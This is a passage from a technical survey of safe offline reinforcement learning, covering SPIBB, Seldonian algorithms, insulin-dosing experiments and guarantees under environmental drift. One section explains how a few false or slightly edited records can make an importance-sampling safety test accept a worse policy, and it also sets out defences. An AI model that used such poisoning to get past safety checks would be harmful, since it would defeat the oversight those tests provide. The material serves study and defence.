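Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that this assumption fails in very simple environments. If 100 recorded mornings lead equally often to four different afternoons, each afternoon has 25 records. The error is proportional to one over the square root of the count, so it is twice as large for each afternoon as for the morning. At γ = 0.95, the assumption allows it to grow by only about 5%. Even two equally likely afternoons break the assumption for any γ above 0.71. In random environments like those of the SPIBB experiments, they found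 no case with γ above 0.6 in which the assumption held for every state and action.

This invalidates the proof, but it does not show that Soft-SPIBB returns worse policies more often than δ allows. In Scholl and colleagues' experiments, Soft-SPIBB was safer than the original SPIBB.

Their repair requires the new policy to choose, in every state, actions at least as good on average as the old policy's, judged by the returns that followed those actions in the data. Nadjahi and colleagues had a theorem for a similar constraint, but their algorithms did not generally satisfy that constraint. The theorem's proof also applied Hoeffding's inequality to values calculated from M̂, which are not averages of independent observations. If the recorded returns are independent, the inequality applies to them, and the loss is at most εG_max/(1 − γ) in every state with probability at least 1 − δ, where G_max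 is the largest possible return.

Scholl and colleagues tested this on Wet Chicken, a problem in which a boat earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall, but starts again if it goes over. The old policy scores 29.5 and the best possible one 43.1. They set ε = 0.01, which limits the loss to 8 and guarantees a score of at least 21.5. With 5,000 recorded steps, the worst 1% of policies averaged 29.6. With a million steps they averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with an error function that accounts for the variance. The guarantee held in all 10,000 runs. When the researchers tuned the same algorithm for performance instead, they chose δ = 1 and ε = 1, which give no guarantee.

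They left the original SPIBB out of this test because the theorem required too much data. For a loss of at most 8 they calculated a threshold of 1.83 million visits per state and action at δ = 0.05. (That figure actually corresponds to δ = 0.95. At 0.05 the formula gives 2.07 million.)

### Several objectives

A baker who cares about profit and waste can combine them into one reward, but that reward may improve even when waste increases a lot. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) lets the user weight the objectives freely and requires the new policy to be at least as good as π_b on each one, up to an error. It combines Soft-SPIBB's budget with a constraint in each state for every objective. With a single objective, maximising the value satisfies this constraint automatically because π_b is always among the options, but maximising a weighted sum can make one objective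 worse.

They tested the method on 100 random grids with δ = 0.1, counting a failure whenever the new policy was worse than the old one on either of two objectives. Maximising the weighted sum alone failed often, regardless of the amount of data. Their method kept the failure rate below 10% when they tuned ε. Their theorem has the same form as the one Scholl and colleagues later corrected, and it also relies on action values from the estimated model, so it may need the same correction.

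Satija and colleagues also used records from 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. One objective was survival, and the other penalised treatments that doctors had given fewer than ten times in similar cases. In 722 of 750 patient states, doctors usually gave no vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A policy trained only for survival recommended them in 562 of those states. A policy that weighted both objectives equally recommended them in 93. Its estimated survival score was 86.8, compared with 64.8 for the doctors. These are estimates from old records, and Satija and colleagues warn that the policies are not ready for use on patients.

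### Smaller error terms

Most of SPIBB's error term comes from allowing for every possible group of next states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by treating each transition as a series of two-way choices. With 25 possible next squares, the first choice is whether the next square is square 1, the second is whether it is square 2 if it isn't square 1, and so on. Because each choice has only two outcomes, the factor 2^|S| disappears and the required threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of states. The algorithm stays the same. With 1,000 states and four actions, the threshold falls by a factor of about 33. The paper tightens the bound further by replacing the general inequality with one designed for two-way outcomes, based on the beta distribution.

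Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, modify the algorithm instead. Their method, Decision Points RL, changes the policy in a state only if some action there has at least N∧ visits and an average return at least as high as the old policy's average in that state. Otherwise it defers to the existing decision-maker. On the baker's rainy mornings, the habit averages 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 95 + 0.1 × 130 = 89.50 euros and a half batch averages 95, so the new policy is always to bake half a batch. The method can drop the full batches that SPIBB keeps at 10%, because it compares the half batch with the habit as a whole and doesn't need a separate estimate of a full batch's value.

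The error term is (V_max / (1 − γ)) × √( ln(C/δ) / N∧ ), where C counts only the pairs of state and action with at least N∧ visits. For the 5 × 5 grid at δ = 0.05, before subtracting any estimated gain, the bounds compare as follows:

| Bound | Error with N∧ = 20 | N∧ needed for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SPIBB | 128 | 33 million |
| Wienhöft and colleagues, two-way choices | 96 | 18 million |
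| Wienhöft and colleagues, beta distribution | 63 | 13 million |
| Decision Points RL, if all 100 pairs qualify | 12 | 0.3 million |

Decision Points RL needs about a hundredth as much data as the original bound, but an error of 12 is still useless when returns lie between 0 and 1.

In 2025, *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* still listed the beta version as the best known bound for SPIBB, and reduced the data needed by using extra knowledge of the environment. If the user knows that a robot slips with the same probability on every square of a grid, the algorithm can pool the counts from all the squares to estimate that probability. It can also rule out some actions that cannot be optimal whatever the probabilities are. In experiments this reduced the data needed by several orders of magnitude, but the user must know the structure.

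These methods all keep the behaviour policy where data are scarce, so they don't help if that policy is dangerous there. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this with a *shield*, which removes actions before SPIBB chooses among the rest. The user lists the unsafe states and the possible transitions. The algorithm then calculates a range for each transition probability and excludes actions whose worst-case risk of reaching an unsafe state is too high. On four test problems, the shield mostly improved both average and worst-case results, especially with little data.

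### Finite states or known probabilities

SPIBB's theorem requires a finite list of states and enough visits to some of them. Laroche and colleagues also built a neural-network version, which the theorem doesn't cover. It counts a visit to a similar state as a partial visit. On a simulated helicopter, it improved on the behaviour policy, while an ordinary network did much worse. *Deep SPI* (2025) argues that model-based bounds of this kind are typically intractable in complex settings because they have to hold for all states and actions at once.

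Importance sampling works with any number of states, but the user must know the probabilities with which π_b acted. SPIBB also needs those probabilities, to copy them. Researchers have proved versions of its bounds for an estimated π_b, but Sharma and colleagues found that SPIBB's worst results got worse when they used an estimate instead of the true policy. Decision Points RL doesn't need to know π_b, because it can leave a decision to the doctor or baker without knowing how they will make it. In records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, it left the decision to the doctor more than 95% of the time.

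A model helps most when episodes are long. With importance sampling, the baker needed about 30 million customers to confirm by Hoeffding's inequality that offering more sourdough over ten visits was an improvement. If she assumes instead that each tasting is independent and that its outcome depends only on the loaf, she only has to show that sourdough sells better than rye. If the observed rates are 70% and 50%, the same inequality requires about 184 tastings of each loaf, or 37 customers with ten visits each.

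But suppose customers tire of sourdough, and buy it 90% of the time if they tasted rye on their last visit and 50% of the time if they tasted sourdough. Her coin flips average these to 70%, so the ledger shows the same sales rates as before, and her model still predicts that the new policy will sell to 68% of customers. But from the second visit on, the new policy would sell to only about 54%, compared with 60% under the coin. More data would not correct the model unless she added the previous loaf to the state. Importance sampling would give the right answer on average without that change, because it weights each customer's whole history.

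## Adjusting insulin doses for a simulated patient

Most of the guarantees so far limit the chance of a lower expected return. But the return is a single number, so a policy can cause more of one kind of harm and offset it with gains elsewhere. In their 2019 *Science* paper, Thomas and colleagues let the user apply the guarantee to a different quantity. They tested this on insulin dosing, which has a side effect that can be fatal.

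### A better score with more low blood sugar

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, and many inject a dose before each meal. If the dose is too small, blood sugar stays high, which damages the body over the years. If the dose is too large, blood sugar falls too low (hypoglycaemia), which can cause confusion, coma and death. Severe hypoglycaemia can triple the chance of dying within five years.

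A simple formula for the dose, in units of insulin, is

dose = carbohydrate in the meal / CR + (blood sugar − target) / CF.

A doctor has to tune CR and CF for each patient. Suppose a meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate, blood sugar is 158 mg/dL and the target is 108. With CR = 10 and CF = 12.5, the dose is 6 + 4 = 10 units. With CR = 8.5 and CF = 10, the dose rises to 12.1 units. For the simulated patient in the main experiment, the first pair is close to the best possible, and the second causes frequent hypoglycaemia.

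The return for a day is minus the average of a penalty that applies every minute. The penalty is the squared distance from 108, divided by 3,246 when blood sugar is above 108 and by 1,623 when it is below. A low reading therefore costs twice as much as an equally distant high one. An invented patient, whose blood sugar is always at one of three levels, shows why this may not be enough:

| | Present doses | Larger doses |
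|---|---|---|
| Hours a day at 188 (high) | 6 | 3 |
| Hours a day at 108 (target) | 17 | 17 |
| Hours a day at 68 (low) | 1 | 4 |
| Return | −0.53 | −0.41 |
| Part of the return due to low readings | −0.04 | −0.16 |

With the larger doses, the patient's blood sugar is low instead of high for three hours. The high reading is twice as far from the target as the low one, so an hour at the high reading still lowers the return twice as much. The return therefore improves even though the patient spends four times as long with low blood sugar. An algorithm that constrains only the return could correctly accept the larger doses.

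### A second return that measures harm

Thomas and colleagues ask the user for a second return, r′, that scores only the harm. Write J′(π) for its expected value under policy π. The guarantee keeps its form, with J′ in place of J:

Pr(J′(a(D)) ≥ J′(π_b)) ≥ 1 − δ.

The last row of the table shows r′. It is lower for the larger doses (−0.16 instead of −0.04), so the algorithm may return those doses on at most a fraction δ of datasets.

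The user only needs to recognise a bad outcome to write r′. A doctor could set r′ = −1 for any day with a dangerous low and 0 for every other day. J′ is then minus the probability of a day with a dangerous low. If the current doses lead to dangerous lows on 2% of days, the new doses must not raise that percentage. The doctor doesn't have to know which values of CR and CF are dangerous. The shield in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* requires more knowledge, because its user has to list the unsafe states in advance.

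This constraint replaces the one on the return. The algorithm still tries to raise J, but nothing limits the probability that J falls unless the user adds the ordinary return as a second constraint with its own δ.

### Why not use a heavier penalty?

An alternative is to keep one return and penalise low blood sugar more, but the right penalty depends on how the available policies would affect the patient, which the doctor doesn't know. For the patient in the table, doubling the penalty for low readings makes the two policies tie, so any larger increase would make the algorithm choose the present doses. If the larger doses had removed five high hours for each extra low one, the penalty would have had to grow more than tenfold to have the same effect.

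Thomas and colleagues show the same difficulty in predicting the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students without favouring either sex. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the average prediction errors for men and women differed by 0.26 grade points. A weight of 1 reduced this gap to 0.04, but it still exceeded the 0.05 limit more often than δ allowed. A user can decide what gap is tolerable without analysing any data, but would have to analyse data to find a weight that achieves it.

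Even with a well-chosen weight, the algorithm may select a dangerous policy by chance. It applies the penalty to recorded days, and if the policy happens to look harmless on those days, there is little to penalise, however large the weight.

Penalties suit harms that the user is willing to trade off against other goals. High insulin levels over many years have some ill effects, but these are minor compared with those of hypoglycaemia. A doctor could penalise the amount of insulin in the main return and keep the constraint for low blood sugar.

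### Testing every candidate on all the data

In this experiment, a policy is a pair of values (CR, CF) that the patient uses for a whole day. The doctor specifies a range for each value, and the dose calculator draws a new pair at random every morning. The behaviour policy is therefore a probability distribution over policies, μ_b, uniform over the rectangle formed by the two ranges. The candidates μ₁, …, μ_l are uniform distributions over smaller rectangles inside it. The pairs must vary because a patient who used the same pair every day would have no records of any other.

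This design avoids the huge importance weights of long episodes because each weight is a ratio for one draw per day, not a product over every decision. In the experiment, each candidate covers a quarter of the original rectangle, so the weight is 4 for days whose draw fell inside the candidate's rectangle and 0 for the others. The algorithm uses a version of importance sampling that discards the zeros and rescales the rest, which here means averaging r′ over the days with nonzero weight.

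With one constraint, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Calculate an upper bound β on J′(μ_b) from all the recorded days.
2. Calculate a lower bound on J′(μᵢ) for each of the l candidates.
3. Keep the candidates whose lower bound is at least β.
4. Return the remaining candidate with the highest estimated ordinary return, or No Solution Found if none remain.

There are l lower bounds and one upper bound, and each may fail with probability δ/(l + 1). By the union bound, they all hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Then, for every candidate that remains,

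J′(μᵢ) ≥ its lower bound ≥ β ≥ J′(μ_b).

Here is an invented case with three candidates and β = −0.050:

| Candidate | Lower bound on J′ | Estimated return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger doses | −0.110 | −0.100 | Fails the constraint |
| Slightly smaller doses | −0.045 | −0.104 | Returned |
| Much smaller doses | −0.020 | −0.118 | Passes, but has a lower return |

An algorithm without the constraint would have returned the larger doses.

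The 2015 algorithm had to reserve data for the safety test because it used data to construct its candidate. Here the user fixes the list of candidates before the algorithm receives any data, and the bounds hold for all of them at once. The guarantee therefore holds whichever candidate the algorithm picks and whatever data it uses to pick it. This lets the algorithm use every recorded day both to test the candidates and to choose among them.

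Testing many candidates requires wider margins. With 27 candidates and δ = 0.05, each bound gets a failure probability of 0.05/28 ≈ 0.0018. The algorithm uses Student's t-test, so it is quasi-Seldonian. After a month, a candidate's rectangle contains about eight days, and the t-test then subtracts about 4.3 standard errors, compared with 1.9 for a single test at 0.05. Comparing a lower bound for the new policy with an upper bound for the old one makes the algorithm more cautious still. The method can only return a policy from the list, so someone has to think of a few good candidates in advance.

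### The diabetes experiment

Thomas and colleagues used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials of type 1 diabetes treatments. Each episode was one day, with three meals of random size at random times. The main experiment used one simulated adult and starting ranges of 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, which included both near-optimal and dangerous settings. The second return, r′, was the part of the ordinary return due to readings below 108, as in the invented example, and δ was 0.05.

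The Seldonian algorithm ran 200 times on simulated records of up to a year. It was compared with a standard method that chose the candidate with the highest estimated return from the same 27, with no constraint. The standard method always changed the doses, and with little data it often increased low blood sugar, even though its return penalised low readings twice as heavily as high ones. Some of its policies also had a lower return than the starting range.

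The Seldonian algorithm did not increase low blood sugar in any trial. It sometimes found a change after one month, and always did after five months (the supplement says "roughly 180 days", which is closer to six). Every change also raised the expected return, although the constraint didn't require this. The safety test caused little delay for this patient, since the Seldonian algorithm began to make changes frequently at around the point where the standard method's rate of harmful changes fell to about 5%, with about 75 days of data.

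With no failures in 200 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The result also depended partly on a control variate: the algorithm used a rough model of the patient to predict each day's outcome and cancel some of the random variation in its estimates. The settings that looked best under this model would have caused frequent hypoglycaemia, but the model was accurate enough to reduce the variation. Without the control variate, the algorithm did sometimes increase the prevalence of low blood sugar, though with a probability well below 5%.

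The algorithm's changes often increased the time the patient spent with *high* blood sugar, which r′ did not measure. Thomas and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with other constraints, using 32 trials for each:

- When r′ counted only the time below 70 mg/dL, the algorithm needed more data, probably because most readings then carried no information about the harm. It still met the 5% limit.
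- When r′ counted the time above 180 mg/dL, the algorithm returned No Solution Found in every trial. All 27 candidates would have either increased high blood sugar or lowered the ordinary return.
- When r′ was the ordinary return, the constraint became the one from 2015, and the algorithm again met the limit.

Starting from a worse range (CR between 20 and 30, CF between 5 and 10), the algorithm reduced both high and low blood sugar. It also kept the failure rate well below 5% for all ten simulated adults under each of the four constraints.

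The guarantee applies to one patient, because the dataset contains only days of data from that patient. The algorithm may change the doses only if the data give enough confidence that the change won't increase the harm to that patient. A clinical trial, by contrast, might show that a new dose calculator helps patients on average even though it harms some of them.

### Limits on clinical use

Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of principle and say that nobody should use the algorithm in clinical practice as it stands. The simulator is imperfect, and the dose formula ignores physical activity and any insulin still active from earlier injections. A real system might also adjust the target and the slow-acting insulin that patients take between meals. Doctors would have to decide which harm to constrain, and whether slightly more episodes of mildly low blood sugar are acceptable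 in return for far fewer episodes of high blood sugar. They would then need to simulate the planned treatment more closely before trying it on anyone.

Two further problems arise outside the simulator. The guarantee covers the doses the algorithm returns, but not the months of random variation that produce the data, and in the main experiment the patient spent some of those days on settings that cause frequent hypoglycaemia. The t-test also treats days as independent, but in real patients repeated moderate lows make the next one harder to notice, so a bad week can affect the weeks that follow.

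### The Seldonian Toolkit

*Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, presents software for regression, classification and reinforcement learning that lets engineers use such algorithms without designing them. The user supplies the data, the form of the policy, δ and the constraints, each typed as a line of text. In the toolkit's *Tutorial H*, for example, the line `J_pi_new_IS >= -0.25` requires the new policy's expected return, estimated by importance sampling, to be at least −0.25.

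The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* repeats the insulin experiment with an open-source simulator and a different virtual patient, whose blood sugar was less volatile than most. The new policy can be any square box with a third of the original's area. There are infinitely many such boxes, so the algorithm has to split the data, using half the days to search and half to test. In an earlier version, the search could also choose the size of the box, and it overfitted by shrinking the box until only a few recorded days were left inside.

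The results of 100 trials were similar. The Seldonian algorithm never broke the constraint and matched the return of an unconstrained method, which did break it with up to 100 days of data. The Seldonian algorithm made its first changes after about 15 days but needed about 1,000 days to make a change in every trial. That is several times as long as in the *Science* experiment, but the patients, simulators and estimators differ too much to attribute the difference to the split alone.

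This version requires J′ ≥ −5.4, a fixed threshold that the developers estimated by simulating 5,000 days under the behaviour policy. A doctor would need nearly 14 years of records to have as much data. With less data, the estimate could be too low, and the algorithm could then accept a policy that causes more harm than the behaviour policy. The upper bound β in the *Science* algorithm allows for this error.

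### Choosing a policy for unfamiliar teammates

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* applies the same method to an agent that must cooperate with agents it has never trained with. In a warehouse, for example, a robot might do best to move quickly around cautious robots and slowly around reckless ones. The user supplies recorded episodes, a list of candidate policies, a list of possible teammate types and a score for desirable behaviour, such as avoiding collisions. The algorithm calculates a lower bound on each candidate's expected score and, among the candidates whose bound reaches a fixed threshold, returns the one with the highest estimated return. Because the threshold is fixed, the algorithm doesn't need to bound a baseline, so each of the ℓ candidates gets δ/ℓ instead of δ/(ℓ + 1).

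These episodes can have 200 steps, so importance weights become a problem again. The researchers use a *doubly robust* estimator, which predicts a policy's score from a model and uses importance weights only to correct the model's errors. A good model reduces the variance because it leaves little to correct, and even a bad one doesn't bias the estimate as long as the probabilities of the agent's recorded actions are known. The model includes the teammates, and the algorithm infers their type by finding the one that best explains their recorded actions. The method does split the data, but it uses one part to fit this model rather than to find a candidate.

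The estimator assumes that the teammates' choices don't depend on the agent's policy and that the teammates behave the same way after the change as before. This is plausible for robots with fixed software, but people often adapt to a new colleague.

The researchers tested the method on three games:

| Game | Desired behaviour | δ | Mistakes by an unconstrained method | Results of the Seldonian method |
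|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain World, three players who advance only if they all choose the same action | Agreement | 0.15 | 10–25% of runs | No mistakes; with the t-test, a policy in about 25% of runs with 20 episodes |
| Blackjack with a teammate | Agreement | 0.05 | Frequent | Needed about 5,000 episodes; rare mistakes on very small datasets with the t-test, none with the strict bound |
| Level-based foraging, two players who collect food together | High return | 0.05 | None from 5,000 episodes | No mistakes; with the t-test, a policy in about 75% of runs with 10,000 episodes |

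In the first two games, the policy with the highest return did not always agree with its teammates often enough, so the constraint made a difference. In foraging, the desired behaviour was the return itself. With 5,000 or more episodes of foraging, the unconstrained method made no mistakes, while the Seldonian method still sometimes output no policy. Without the model, per-decision importance sampling rarely found an acceptable policy in Chain World and never did in blackjack.

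The evidence from the larger games is weaker. The researchers ran foraging only ten times for each dataset size and behaviour policy. In both blackjack and foraging, they also restricted the estimates to a plausible range to reduce their variance. This can bias the estimates, in which case the proof of the strict bound no longer applies exactly.

In those two games, the candidates included neural networks trained with a standard reinforcement learning method. The safety test doesn't depend on the training method, so a user could also test policies from an outside supplier. Prinster and colleagues object that a Seldonian algorithm can reject a policy that someone else has trained but can't make it safer, whereas their own method adjusts how far an untested policy may depart from a safe one. If every candidate is unsafe, the Seldonian algorithm will keep returning No Solution Found until someone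 supplies a better one.

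## False records and changed environments

The guarantees so far assume that every episode happened as recorded, and that the new policy will run in the environment that produced the records. But a nurse may enter the wrong drug, or a new office block may change who comes to the bakery. The safety test can then accept worse policies more often than δ allows, even though it works as designed.

### What one false episode can do

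Ozisik and Thomas study the first problem by imagining an attacker who adds k false episodes to the n genuine ones in the test data. The attacker knows both policies, the data, the standard, the bound and δ, and wants a policy worse than π_b to pass. An attacker could also try to block a good policy, but that wouldn't violate the guarantee because the old policy would stay in use. Most bad records are accidents, but a test that withstands k false episodes chosen by an attacker also withstands k recorded by mistake.

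Suppose that customers in the ten-visit bakery actually prefer rye, which sells 70% of the time, to sourdough, which sells 50% of the time. The baker's coin flip still earns 0.60. The new policy, which offers sourdough 90% of the time, earns 0.52 and should fail.

The test averages the weighted returns. A false customer who tasted sourdough on all ten visits and never bought has the maximum weight of 357 but a return of 0, so adds nothing to the total. One who tasted rye ten times and always bought has a return of 1 but a weight of about one ten-millionth. The most damaging false record shows ten tastings of sourdough and ten sales, because it has both the largest weight and the largest return. The baker can't easily tell that it's false, because she doesn't know how her customers behave and about one genuine customer in 1,024 tastes sourdough every time.

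Ozisik and Thomas measure a test's vulnerability by how far the user would have to raise the standard to cancel the attack. They call a test secure with constant α if, for every choice of k false episodes,

Pr(a policy worse than π_b passes with the standard set at J(π_b) + α) < δ.

A smaller α means a more robust test. The smallest sufficient α depends on the unknown distribution of episodes, so they calculate an upper limit on it. For Hoeffding's bound with returns between 0 and 1 and a largest weight of b, the limit is

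α′ = b × [ √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) − √(ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k)) + k / (n + k) ].

The last term covers the rise in the average, which is largest when all the genuine weighted returns are zero. The two square roots account for the slightly smaller margin that the test subtracts because it counts the false episodes as extra data. With 1,000 customers, one false record, δ = 0.05 and b = 357, the limit is

357 × (0.03870 − 0.03868 + 0.00100) ≈ 0.364.

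So a single false customer record can raise the lower bound by about 0.36, when the two policies differ by only 0.08. To guard against one such record, the baker would have to require an expected return of 0.96.

### Weighted importance sampling

In this example, one false record is still not enough to get the policy accepted. Hoeffding's margin is 13.8 with 1,000 customers, so the lower bound starts near −13.3, and the attacker needs 40 false customers to lift it above 0.60. Each adds about b/n to the average, and the margin is b√(ln(1/δ)/2n), so the number needed is roughly

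√( n ln(1/δ) / 2 ),

which doesn't depend on b. It grows only with the square root of n, so a smaller share of false records is enough in a larger dataset. With 30 million customers, about 7,600 false ones, or 0.025%, would be enough for a policy worth 0.59 to pass.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. Its α′ is therefore at most slightly over 1, however large the weights are. But 1 is the whole range of returns, so a single false record could in principle make the worst possible policy look like the best.

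Suppose the weights of the bakery's genuine customers add up to 1,000, their expected total, and the estimate for the new policy is 0.52. Adding one false customer with a weight of 357, or 26% of the new total, raises the estimate to 0.65. Ozisik and Thomas subtract a margin based on returns of at most 1. Here the margin is 0.04, so the lower bound becomes 0.61 and the policy passes.

The weighted test fails after one false record and the ordinary test after 40. The ordinary test tolerates more because its margin is so large that it would also reject an excellent policy with the same largest weight, so this tolerance doesn't make it a better choice. A test with enough data to accept real improvements tolerates far fewer false records.

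### Capping the weights

Ozisik and Thomas propose an algorithm called Panacea, which replaces any importance weight above a cap c with c. The user chooses a tolerable α and states an upper limit on the number of false episodes, k. For Hoeffding's bound, the algorithm then sets

c = α / [ √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) − √(ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k)) + k / (n + k) ].

This is the previous formula solved for the largest weight. With 1,000 customers, k = 1 and α = 0.05, the cap is about 49. If the baker leaves the standard at 0.60, an accepted policy is worth at least 0.55 with probability at least 95%. To restore the original guarantee, she has to raise the standard to 0.65.

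This protection depends on a new assumption, that at most k records are false. If the baker allows for one false record and there are ten, the protection no longer holds. Ozisik and Thomas suggest estimating k from known error rates, such as those of the software that turns doctors' notes into data. Allowing for ten false records would reduce the baker's cap to about 5.

Capping also makes the test miss improvements. In the original bakery, sourdough sells better and the new policy is worth 0.68. Customers who taste sourdough ten times contribute 0.24 of that. With a cap of 49 they contribute only 0.03, so the average weighted return tends towards 0.47, well below the standard. The cap rises if n grows while k stays at 1. But if one record in every thousand is false, the cap stays near 50 and this policy won't pass however much data the baker collects.

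### The gridworld and diabetes experiments

Ozisik and Thomas tested the attack on a 3 × 3 grid and on a diabetes simulator. On the grid, the behaviour policy's expected return was about 0.797 and the new policy's was 0.728. In the diabetes problem, the policies were again probability distributions over the insulin settings CR and CF, and the expected returns were 0.218 for the behaviour policy and 0.145 for the new one. Each false record in the diabetes data combined the pair of settings that had the largest importance weight with a perfect return of 1.

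Each dataset had 1,500 genuine episodes, and the results are averages over 750 trials. The table gives the number of false episodes at which the average lower bound reached the standard, so that the worse policy began to pass:

| Test | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights, grid | 49 | Never at α = 0.1; 68 at α = 0.5; 55 at α = 1; 50 at α = 5 |
| Ordinary weights, diabetes | 49 | Never at α = 0.1; 59 at α = 0.5; 53 at α = 1; 49 at α = 5 |
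| Weighted, grid | 1 | Never |
| Weighted, diabetes | 1 | 65 at α = 0.01 and at α = 0.5; 1 at α = 1 |

"Never" means not within the range tested, which went up to about 150 false episodes. Without a cap, the probability of accepting the worse policy jumped from about 0% to about 100% at the numbers shown. The 49 false episodes were 3.2% of the data, which Ozisik and Thomas compare to a morning's records from a badly configured insulin pump. The number is 49 in both problems because the weights are so large that the returns hardly matter. A more exact version of the square-root formula gives 49 for n = 1,500 and δ = 0.05.

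The capped results are less reassuring than they look because, when α is 0.5, false records can still raise the lower bound by as much as 0.5. That is about seven times the difference between the policies, so, unsurprisingly, enough false records succeed.

The capped weighted test has a different problem. A very low cap makes all the weights nearly equal, and the estimate is then the average of the recorded returns, which is close to J(π_b) whatever the new policy is, so the test provides little information about that policy. This probably explains the 65 in the diabetes problem. If 1,500 episodes average 0.218 and 65 false ones have a return of 1, the overall average is 0.250, and subtracting Hoeffding's margin leaves 0.219, just above the standard. The same calculation for the grid gives a bound below the standard even with 150 false episodes, which also fits.

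The experiments also gave Panacea the true value of k, which a user wouldn't know. They used only new policies that were worse than the old ones, so they don't measure how many good policies the cap would have rejected.

### Edited records and certified training

An attacker may find it easier to alter existing records slightly than to invent extreme ones. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) calculated how sensitive an estimate is to each record, then slightly changed the most influential records. Changing 3–5% of the recorded states caused errors of more than 340% in the estimated value of the best policy for a simulated HIV treatment, and more than 100% on Mountain Car.

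Lobo and colleagues attacked five methods and found weighted importance sampling among the more robust, whereas a single false record made it fail in the earlier experiments. The results are compatible because the attacks differ. Lobo and colleagues limited how far each record could change, so the attacker couldn't insert an ideal episode. They also assumed that the user estimates π_b from the data, and they altered the states to distort that estimate. A Seldonian algorithm that knows π_b's probabilities avoids this attack, although false actions or rewards can still mislead it.

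Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, protect the training of the policy instead of the safety test. They add random noise during training, using a technique from data privacy, so that changing up to r records can alter the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about e^ε. For returns between 0 and b, they prove that

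J(policy from false data) ≥ e^(−ε) × (J(policy from clean data) − bη),

where η is a small allowance for cases in which the factor doesn't hold. In their experiments, they could guarantee that performance fell by no more than half with up to 7% of the data corrupted. The earlier method they compare with could tolerate only 0.008%.

This guarantee compares the new policy with the one that clean data would have produced, not with π_b. If clean data would lead the baker to a policy worth 0.68 and ε is 0.5, the guaranteed value is at most 0.41, below the 0.60 she already earns. She would still need a safety test based on reliable records.

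### Generalising to environments nobody has recorded

Even perfect records describe only the environments they came from. A dose calculator that is safe for one patient may harm the next. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents Seldonian algorithms for users who have access to some environments and want a policy that will be safe in others. The new assumption is that the new environments come from the same probability distribution as the available ones.

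Here each environment is one sample. Suppose a bakery chain wants to use one policy in all its future shops and has tried it at 20 existing ones, chosen at random. Even if the chain knows the policy's exact expected return at each of the 20, Hoeffding's margin for the average over all possible shops is √(ln(20)/40) = 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1. Recording another thousand days at each shop wouldn't reduce that margin, but recording 200 shops instead of 20 would reduce it to 0.09.

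The average may also hide bakeries where the policy does badly, so the owner might prefer to limit the share of bakeries that end up worse off. If the policy is at least as good as the old one at all n bakeries tested, and the owner chose it without using their results, then with 95% confidence the share of future bakeries where it is worse is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is 14% for 20 bakeries. Getting it down to 5% takes 59 bakeries without a single failure, and 1% takes 299.

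These calculations treat the policy's performance at each bakery as known exactly. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) say in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* that Kostas and colleagues make the same assumption in their analysis. In practice, the owner has to estimate that performance from a limited number of days at each bakery.

Schnitzer and colleagues remove the assumption in two steps. They first run the policy several times in each sampled environment and calculate a lower bound on its expected return there. Each bound is wrong with probability at most β. They then count how many bounds reach a required level B, and use the count to calculate a limit ε on the share of new environments where the policy's expected return is below B. Their theorem allows for some of the bounds to be wrong, and ε holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

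The extra uncertainty raises ε. With 250 environments, δ = 0.01 and every environment at or above B, ε would be 1.8% if the results were known exactly. If the 250 results are lower bounds with β = 0.0001, the formula for this case gives about 5.9%. A smaller β would reduce ε, but reaching the same B would then take more runs in each environment.

They tested the method on a small grid, two simulated walking robots and a navigation problem, and estimated the true shares from ten million episodes per problem. The limits held in every case and were close to those estimates. Unlike in SPIBB, the number of samples needed doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is.

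But the method has two drawbacks for the baker. The new policy must run in the sampled environments, so the method suits simulators or pilot shops better than a ledger of past days. It also compares the policy with a fixed level B, not with the behaviour policy. Schnitzer and colleagues leave for future work the case where the real environment comes from a different distribution than the test environments, as often happens when a robot moves from a simulator to a factory.

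### When the environment drifts

An environment can also change between the last record and the first day of the new policy. Suppose baking early would have earned 210 euros on the first day of the baker's ledger, but a nearby office has been emptying since, so baking early would earn only 170 by day 200. Her habit earns 180 throughout. Baking early averages 190 over the ledger, so it will pass an ordinary safety test if the random variation is small enough. But if the decline continues, baking early will earn only about 164 by day 230.

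Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, change the guarantee to cover a future episode. Write J_t(π) for a policy's expected return on day t. With n days recorded, the requirement for h days later is

Pr(J_{n+h}(a(D)) ≥ J_{n+h}(π_b)) ≥ 1 − δ.

The old policy's future return is uncertain too, so it needs a forecast as well. Their algorithm, SPIN, splits the data like the 2015 algorithm and tests its candidate policy in four steps:

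1. Estimate what each policy would have earned on each past day, using per-decision importance sampling.
2. Fit a curve to each policy's daily estimates and extend it to day n + h.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the new policy's forecast and an upper bound on the old one's, each with failure probability δ/2.
4. Switch only if the lower bound is higher than the upper bound.

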